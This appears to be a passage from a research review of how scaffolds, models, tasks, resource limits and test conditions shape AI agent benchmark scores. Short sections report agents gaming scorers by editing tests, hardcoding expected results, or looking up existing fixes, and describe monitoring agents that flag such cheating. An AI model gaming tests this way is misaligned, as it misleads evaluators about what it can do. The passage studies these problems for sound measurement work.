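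Testing scaffolds under equal conditions doesn't isolate their effect if the model changes too. *ResearchGym* tested GPT-5 in its own scaffold, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex. All three systems occasionally did very well but were unreliable, which suggests that the unreliability isn't specific to one product. Because each scaffold ran a different model, the results don't show which scaffold is best. The sample was also small. GPT-5 beat the starting methods in 1 of 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

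Web access is easy to overlook. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that others had posted. It now runs coding tests entirely offline and allows only software installation and approved websites in cybersecurity tests.

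Access to existing fixes can change a benchmark score by more than most scaffolds do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved looking up the existing fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the code's later history, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The two drops are equal in log-odds (0.92), so an interaction between the model and the test conditions appears only when they are measured in percentage points (14 and 21). Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web. A new scaffold that searches more often than its baseline could gain many points by finding existing fixes, without making the model any better at fixing bugs itself.

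### Cheating on the scorer

Agents can also raise their scores by editing the tests or writing in the expected results. A scaffold that allows more steps, or tells the model not to give up, may give it more opportunities to do this. Garikaparthi and colleagues had a separate agent read the logs and file changes after each run and flag anything suspicious. They developed this agent by planting known forms of cheating and checking whether it caught them.

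CAISI uses several models to review transcripts and gives them the intended solution, which makes unintended shortcuts easier to recognise. It also rewrote unclear rules. For example, the old prompt for one benchmark of security flaws included a warning that models would fail if they looked up more details about a flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. A cautious model would have avoided this legitimate method, while a less cautious one used it. Both scaffolds in a comparison should contain identically worded rules, and the same reviewers should check transcripts from both.

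### Memory limits and crashed runs

Anthropic measured how much the computer's resources affect a score by running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

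Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended level cut the share of runs that crashed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of those runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculation from scratch and need much less memory.

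The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

Giving both scaffolds the same memory limit could hide a gain that would appear on a larger machine, because a scaffold that tries several commands in parallel may hit a limit that the plain loop never reaches. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each run a certain amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher ceiling, with the two levels close enough that scores at both are about the same. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a ceiling of three times the recommended amount. Scores at the two levels did not differ significantly there (p = 0.40), but that alone does not prove that the same is true for every scaffold. Running both scaffolds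 at a low and a high limit would show whether the measured gain depends on the machine.

The same question applies to time limits, since a rater takes time as well as tokens. An experimenter can check by raising the limit and seeing whether the result changes, as METR did with Claude Code's token budget.

### Faults in the software around the agent

In the tool-interface experiment, a configuration error made one scaffold send GitHub the name of a credential instead of the credential itself, so GitHub rejected every request. The agent still called the MCP tools and partly completed the job at an ordinary cost, and the log recorded no error. The agent mentioned the faulty setting only in its closing message. Alier Forment and colleagues fixed the setting and ran that combination three more times, and the agent finished the job every time. The share of MCP spending that went to failed runs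 fell from over 40% to 12.9%.

Fixing such a fault and rerunning is reasonable, because a rejected credential is unrelated to the quality of the interface. But people tend to look for faults when a result disappoints them. If the engineer investigates only the new scaffold's failures, the repairs will create a gain. It is safer to decide beforehand which faults justify a rerun and to have someone review failures from both scaffolds without knowing which scaffold produced them. The rule should also cover runs that can't be repeated, since dropping such runs instead of counting them as failures doubled Starace's headline gap.

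### Unequal tuning effort

The baseline is usually an old scaffold that nobody is improving anymore, while the new one has had weeks of tuning. A difference between their results may come from the new design or from the extra tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording every round of tuning, including what changed, why, and how it affected the results. If both scaffolds have such a record, readers can check whether the baseline received comparable tuning.

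A stricter approach gives each scaffold the same number of tuning rounds, on the same development tasks, before testing either one. This may still not be fair, because a complicated scaffold has more settings to adjust and may need more rounds to reach its best performance. Testing both scaffolds on fresh tasks after, say, two, five and ten rounds would show whether the gain persists or the baseline catches up. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a single pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each further unit of effort would help.

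## How much of a score belongs to the model, the scaffold and the task

While a controlled experiment measures the effect of one scaffold change, leaderboards hold results for many models, scaffolds and tasks, and analysts have used them to estimate how much each of the three contributes to a score. Variance decomposition, the method they use, divides the variation in results into shares attributed to each factor. Scaffolds explain more of the variation than models do in one analysis, but only 0.3% of it in another.

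### Dividing up the variation

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds and get these invented scores:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| Model B | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The models' averages are 10 points above and below the overall average, so the model contributes 10², or 100, to the variance. The scaffolds' averages are 5 points above and below, so the scaffold contributes 25. If the two effects added up, model A in scaffold X would score 65 − 10 − 5 = 50%. It scores 48%, and each of the other three scores also differs from its predicted value by 2 points, so the interaction between model and scaffold contributes 2², or 4. The total variance is 129, of which the model accounts for 78%, the scaffold for 19% and the interaction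 for 3%.

These shares depend on which models were tested. Suppose a weaker model replaces model B and scores 56% in X and 62% in Y. Scaffold Y is still 10 points better on average, so the scaffold still contributes 25. The models' averages are now only 2 points from the mean, so the model contributes 4. The scaffold's share rises from 19% to 76%, although its average gain is unchanged.

Many analysts use individual runs instead of benchmark scores, with each run scored 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. Task difficulty then accounts for a large share of the variation, because nearly every system solves the easiest tasks and almost none solves the hardest. The remaining variation, called the residual, comes from luck and from tasks that happen to suit a particular model or scaffold.

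Tasks and luck cause so much variation that the model's and scaffold's shares look tiny. When half of all runs succeed, the variance of a single outcome is 0.25, or 2,500 in squared percentage points. Two scaffolds that differ by 10 points contribute 25, or 1% of the total.

### Three estimates of the scaffold's share

Gundlach and colleagues analyzed 18 models using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which researchers at Princeton set up to report both the accuracy and the cost of agents. HAL typically runs models in two scaffolds on each benchmark, one general-purpose and one specialist. Their first regression predicted the log-odds of a score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, and it explained about 52% of the variance. Adding a separate term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

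The largest differences were in cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published scientific papers, the specialist scaffolds sometimes reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold each year, so a saving that large would equal about two years of progress. However, they compared the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models. Switching scaffolds while keeping the same model may save much less.

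Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their benchmark is a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. They ran each of three open-weight models in three scaffolds and counted one attempt per task, for 5,778 runs in total.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
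| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The other 65% was residual.

A third estimate comes from the Corral study of scientific agents, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and one that used structured tool calls, with more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. They also gave each model question-and-answer tests to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each area, then used these estimates to help predict success on the agent tasks.

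Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the area and scope of the task for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and verbosity for 0.1%. Other terms, such as knowledge, presumably make up the rest. Ríos-García and colleagues describe the 41.4% as the base model's share. But their ability estimates vary by area of science, so this figure also includes how well each model suits each area.

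### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they are shares of different totals. The Corral shares leave out the residual. If we leave it out of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 figures too, the scaffold's share rises from 0.3% to 0.8%, closer to Corral's 1.5%. Gundlach and colleagues analysed benchmark scores, which already average over tasks and much of the luck, so their calculation left out most of the variation in single runs.

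A small share can also correspond to a useful gain. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table, the three models average 92.2% in PI and 95.2% in OpenCode. That 3-point difference is more than a third of PI's failure rate. Switching from PI to OpenCode removed almost half of Inkling's failures.

The choice of models matters just as much as in the invented example. Most of the difference between models comes from Inkling. When the model's share is recalculated from the published scores without Inkling, it falls from 2.65% to about 0.06%. The choice of tasks matters too. Dan and colleagues list results for 51 especially hard tasks, on which scores are further below the maximum. By the same calculation, the model's share on those tasks is about 12% and the scaffold's is 0.9%. They selected these tasks because several models had failed them, which probably exaggerates the difference between strong and weak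 models.

The scaffolds in both studies were also fairly similar. ReAct and structured tool calling are both simple loops, and the three coding scaffolds all give the model a shell and let it decide what to do. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the faults they found in agents' reasoning. Their two simple loops are a narrow basis for that conclusion, although they also tried giving agents parts of earlier successful runs, which helped little on the harder problems until the agents had nearly the whole solution.

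Controlling for cost also changes what a comparison of scaffolds measures. Suppose that, across a leaderboard, scores rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in cost. One model scores 60% in two scaffolds but costs $10 per task in one and $1 in the other. The scaffolds are equal on score alone, but a regression that controls for cost predicts a score 20 points lower for the cheaper system, so it estimates that the cheaper scaffold is 20 points better. Strong models also tend to be expensive, so the cost term can account for part of their advantage before the model terms are added.

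Gundlach et al. and Dan et al. can therefore both be right. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but its scores differed by only 1.5 points. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three scaffolds, so the token savings from changing scaffolds also depended on the model.

The effects of scaffolds and benchmarks are hard to separate in HAL because most of its specialist scaffolds ran on a single benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues included a term for each benchmark in their regression, so that a scaffold doesn't get credit for running on an easy one. But a specialist scaffold's term only has to fit one benchmark, while a model's term has to fit all of them. A model that is good at coding and bad at web browsing gets one average value, which fits neither result well. This difference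 probably increased the share of the score attributed to scaffolds.

A later analysis of HAL, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It gave models and scaffolds separate terms for how well they suited each benchmark, and did not control for cost. It found no evidence either way on whether models or scaffolds vary more overall, but it found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds can have similar scores because each solves tasks that the other fails.

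### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

If models and scaffolds contribute separately to a score, it should be possible to predict how a pair will perform before anyone has tested it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. They split ability into two parts. The probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j is

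P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's ability, βⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. The formula has no interaction term, so a scaffold adds the same amount to the log-odds for every model and task.

In one fit to four coding benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33, mini-SWE-agent has −0.46 and a version of OpenHands has 0.55. The average difficulty is 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO, a benchmark where agents must make software run faster. Switching Opus 4.6 from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands would raise the predicted success rate from 92% to 97% on an average SWE-bench Pro task, and from 49% to 73% on an average GSO task.

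Ge and colleagues tested the formula by hiding all the results for some pairs of model and scaffold. Each hidden pair's model and scaffold still appeared elsewhere in the data, in other pairs. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

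| Prediction for unseen pairs | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on the task, whatever the system | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability minus difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard version fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Task difficulty alone gives an AUC of about 0.85. Adding the abilities of the model and the scaffold closes more than three quarters of the gap between that AUC and the AUC of the version with access to the answers.

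AUC measures how well the predictions rank the runs, but a forecaster also needs the predicted score to be accurate. In a separate test with 30 unseen pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted total ability was off by 0.79 on average. Running about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally good estimate. For a task that a system solves half the time, an error of 0.79 means predicting 31% or 69%. The error in the whole benchmark's score is smaller, because many tasks are either very easy or almost impossible for a given system, but it is probably still as large as many of the scaffold gains a forecaster wants to predict.

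The good fit is also weak evidence against interactions. Ge and colleagues tried other ways of combining the two abilities on SWE-bench Verified. Taking whichever ability is larger, which assumes a good scaffold makes up completely for a weak model, gave an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939 for adding them. Such different assumptions fit almost equally well, so we can't learn much from the data about how models and scaffolds combine. Letting some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others didn't improve the AUC either.

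One reason is that 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis occurred only once. The estimated ability of such a scaffold includes anything unusual about its one pairing with a model. Ge and colleagues noticed that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tended to get high ability estimates.

A scaffold's value can change from one benchmark to another, and a single number per scaffold can miss this. Claude Code's estimated ability is −0.71, near the bottom of the list, because Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That was the only one of the four benchmarks with Claude Code results. But on CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code.

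Like the regression by Kim and colleagues, the formula cannot predict the effect of a new scaffold, because θₛ comes entirely from that scaffold's own results. A forecaster could assume that a new scaffold will fall within the range of existing ones, but that range is wide. Apart from a simple retrieval system at −2.95, the estimates run from −1.13 to 1.45. A model that would solve a task half the time in a scaffold of zero ability would solve it 24% of the time in the weakest of these scaffolds and 81% of the time in the strongest. Some of that range is noise from scaffolds with little data. The formula cannot predict the effect of a new model either, because θₘ comes only from that model's own results.

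### How reliably a benchmark ranks models

People often use benchmarks to rank models, which doesn't require predicting exact scores. Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 runs from HAL's nine benchmarks to study how much these rankings depend on the scaffold. They applied generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose results depend on conditions such as the choice of questions or examiners.

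What counts as noise in this theory depends on the claim being made. A company choosing a coding tool wants to know which complete system works best. If a model does well because it suits its scaffold, that advantage is part of what the company is buying. For a researcher comparing the models themselves, the same advantage is noise, because it could disappear with another scaffold.

For rankings of models, Hardy and colleagues define reliability as

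R = var_M / (var_M + var_IM/nᵢ + var_MA/nₐ + var_e/(nᵢ × nₐ))

The terms are variances on the log-odds scale:

- var_M: lasting differences between models
- var_IM: differences in how well models suit particular tasks
- var_MA: differences in how well models suit particular scaffolds
- var_e: the residual

The benchmark has nᵢ tasks, and every model runs in nₐ scaffolds. R is 1 if the ranking contains no noise and 0 if it is all noise. The formula for R leaves out the scaffold's average effect, because a scaffold that helps all models equally does not change their order.

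As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by nᵢ shrink towards zero. The interaction between model and scaffold doesn't, so with unlimited tasks reliability approaches

var_M / (var_M + var_MA/nₐ)

Suppose var_M is 1 and var_MA is 0.5. With one scaffold, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With three scaffolds, it is 1/(1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86. The table also gives values for limited numbers of tasks, assuming that var_IM is 1 and var_e is 3.3.

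| Tasks | One scaffold | Two scaffolds | Three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Running 50 tasks in three scaffolds takes 150 runs per model and ranks the models more reliably than 500 tasks in one scaffold.

On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. For Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

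They also estimated how closely the ranking of models under one scaffold matches the ranking under another when both run the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so its scaffolds may agree moderately or not at all. HAL also usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with a specialist one, and two competing coding tools might agree more. If the models are nearly equal in ability, var_M is small and reliability is low, however good the benchmark is.

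A ranking can also change by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test in which one task was worth about 7 points. GPT-4o tied with Haiku 4.5 in a tool-calling scaffold but came last in ReAct, where it scored 27 points lower. However, Sonnet 4.6's score moved by 13 points when it was rerun in an unchanged scaffold. The change in order is therefore less convincing than the finding that all three models scored lower in ReAct than in the tool-calling scaffold.

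Using several benchmarks makes rankings of general ability more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also compared their estimates of model ability with rankings on four outside benchmarks and found an average agreement of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A simple average of HAL scores reached 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the interval for each improvement includes or touches zero.

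### Stable rankings with inaccurate scores

Another study of much of the same data seems to contradict the low reliabilities. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings remain stable when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga wanted to make testing cheaper by running each new system on only some of a benchmark's tasks. The study used seven HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 33 scaffolds in all.

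The test of a scaffold change had three steps:

1. Set aside every system that uses a particular scaffold.
2. Use the remaining systems to choose a subset of tasks and to fit a regression from results on the subset to the full score.
3. Predict the full scores of the systems set aside from their results on the subset.

With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.92, and the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65). When Ndzomga set aside one system at a time, so that others with the same scaffold could remain in the data, the rank correlation rose to 0.95 and R² to 0.90.

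Ndzomga ranked complete systems and compared each system's results on some tasks with its results on all tasks. A model that suits its scaffold unusually well scores higher on both. The high correlation between the two is therefore consistent with the reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 that Hardy and colleagues found for systems, but it does not show whether a model that leads in one scaffold would also lead in another. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's recommended method reached a rank correlation of 0.91 when the scaffold was new, while Hardy and colleagues put the agreement between scaffolds at 0.151. These figures do not conflict, because they measure different things.

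Part of Ndzomga's correlation is also automatic, because the full score includes the tasks in the subset. The recommended method keeps 95 of the 300 tasks on Online Mind2Web. If all systems were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the average score on 95 tasks would still correlate at about 0.56 with the average on all 300.

Ndzomga suggests that model rankings may also stay the same when the scaffold changes, because even a very good scaffold rarely lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. This is plausible for models that are far apart in ability, but these data do not test it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 ranked in the opposite order on Terminal-Bench when the scaffold was PI instead of OpenHands, though each had only one run per task.

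Predicting scores is harder than predicting ranks because the values have to be right as well as the order. Suppose three systems in a new scaffold score 40%, 50% and 60% on the subset and 30%, 35% and 40% on the full benchmark. The subset ranks them correctly. But if subset and full scores were equal for systems in older scaffolds, a regression fitted to those systems would predict full scores of 40%, 50% and 60%, which are 10 to 20 points too high.

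The new scaffold may not be the main reason Ndzomga's score predictions got worse. R² was even lower, at 0.54, when Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the systems, a test that did not single out new scaffolds. Some of the drop may come from fitting the regression to fewer systems or from calculating R² within small groups. The rank correlation in the random test was still 0.90. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.
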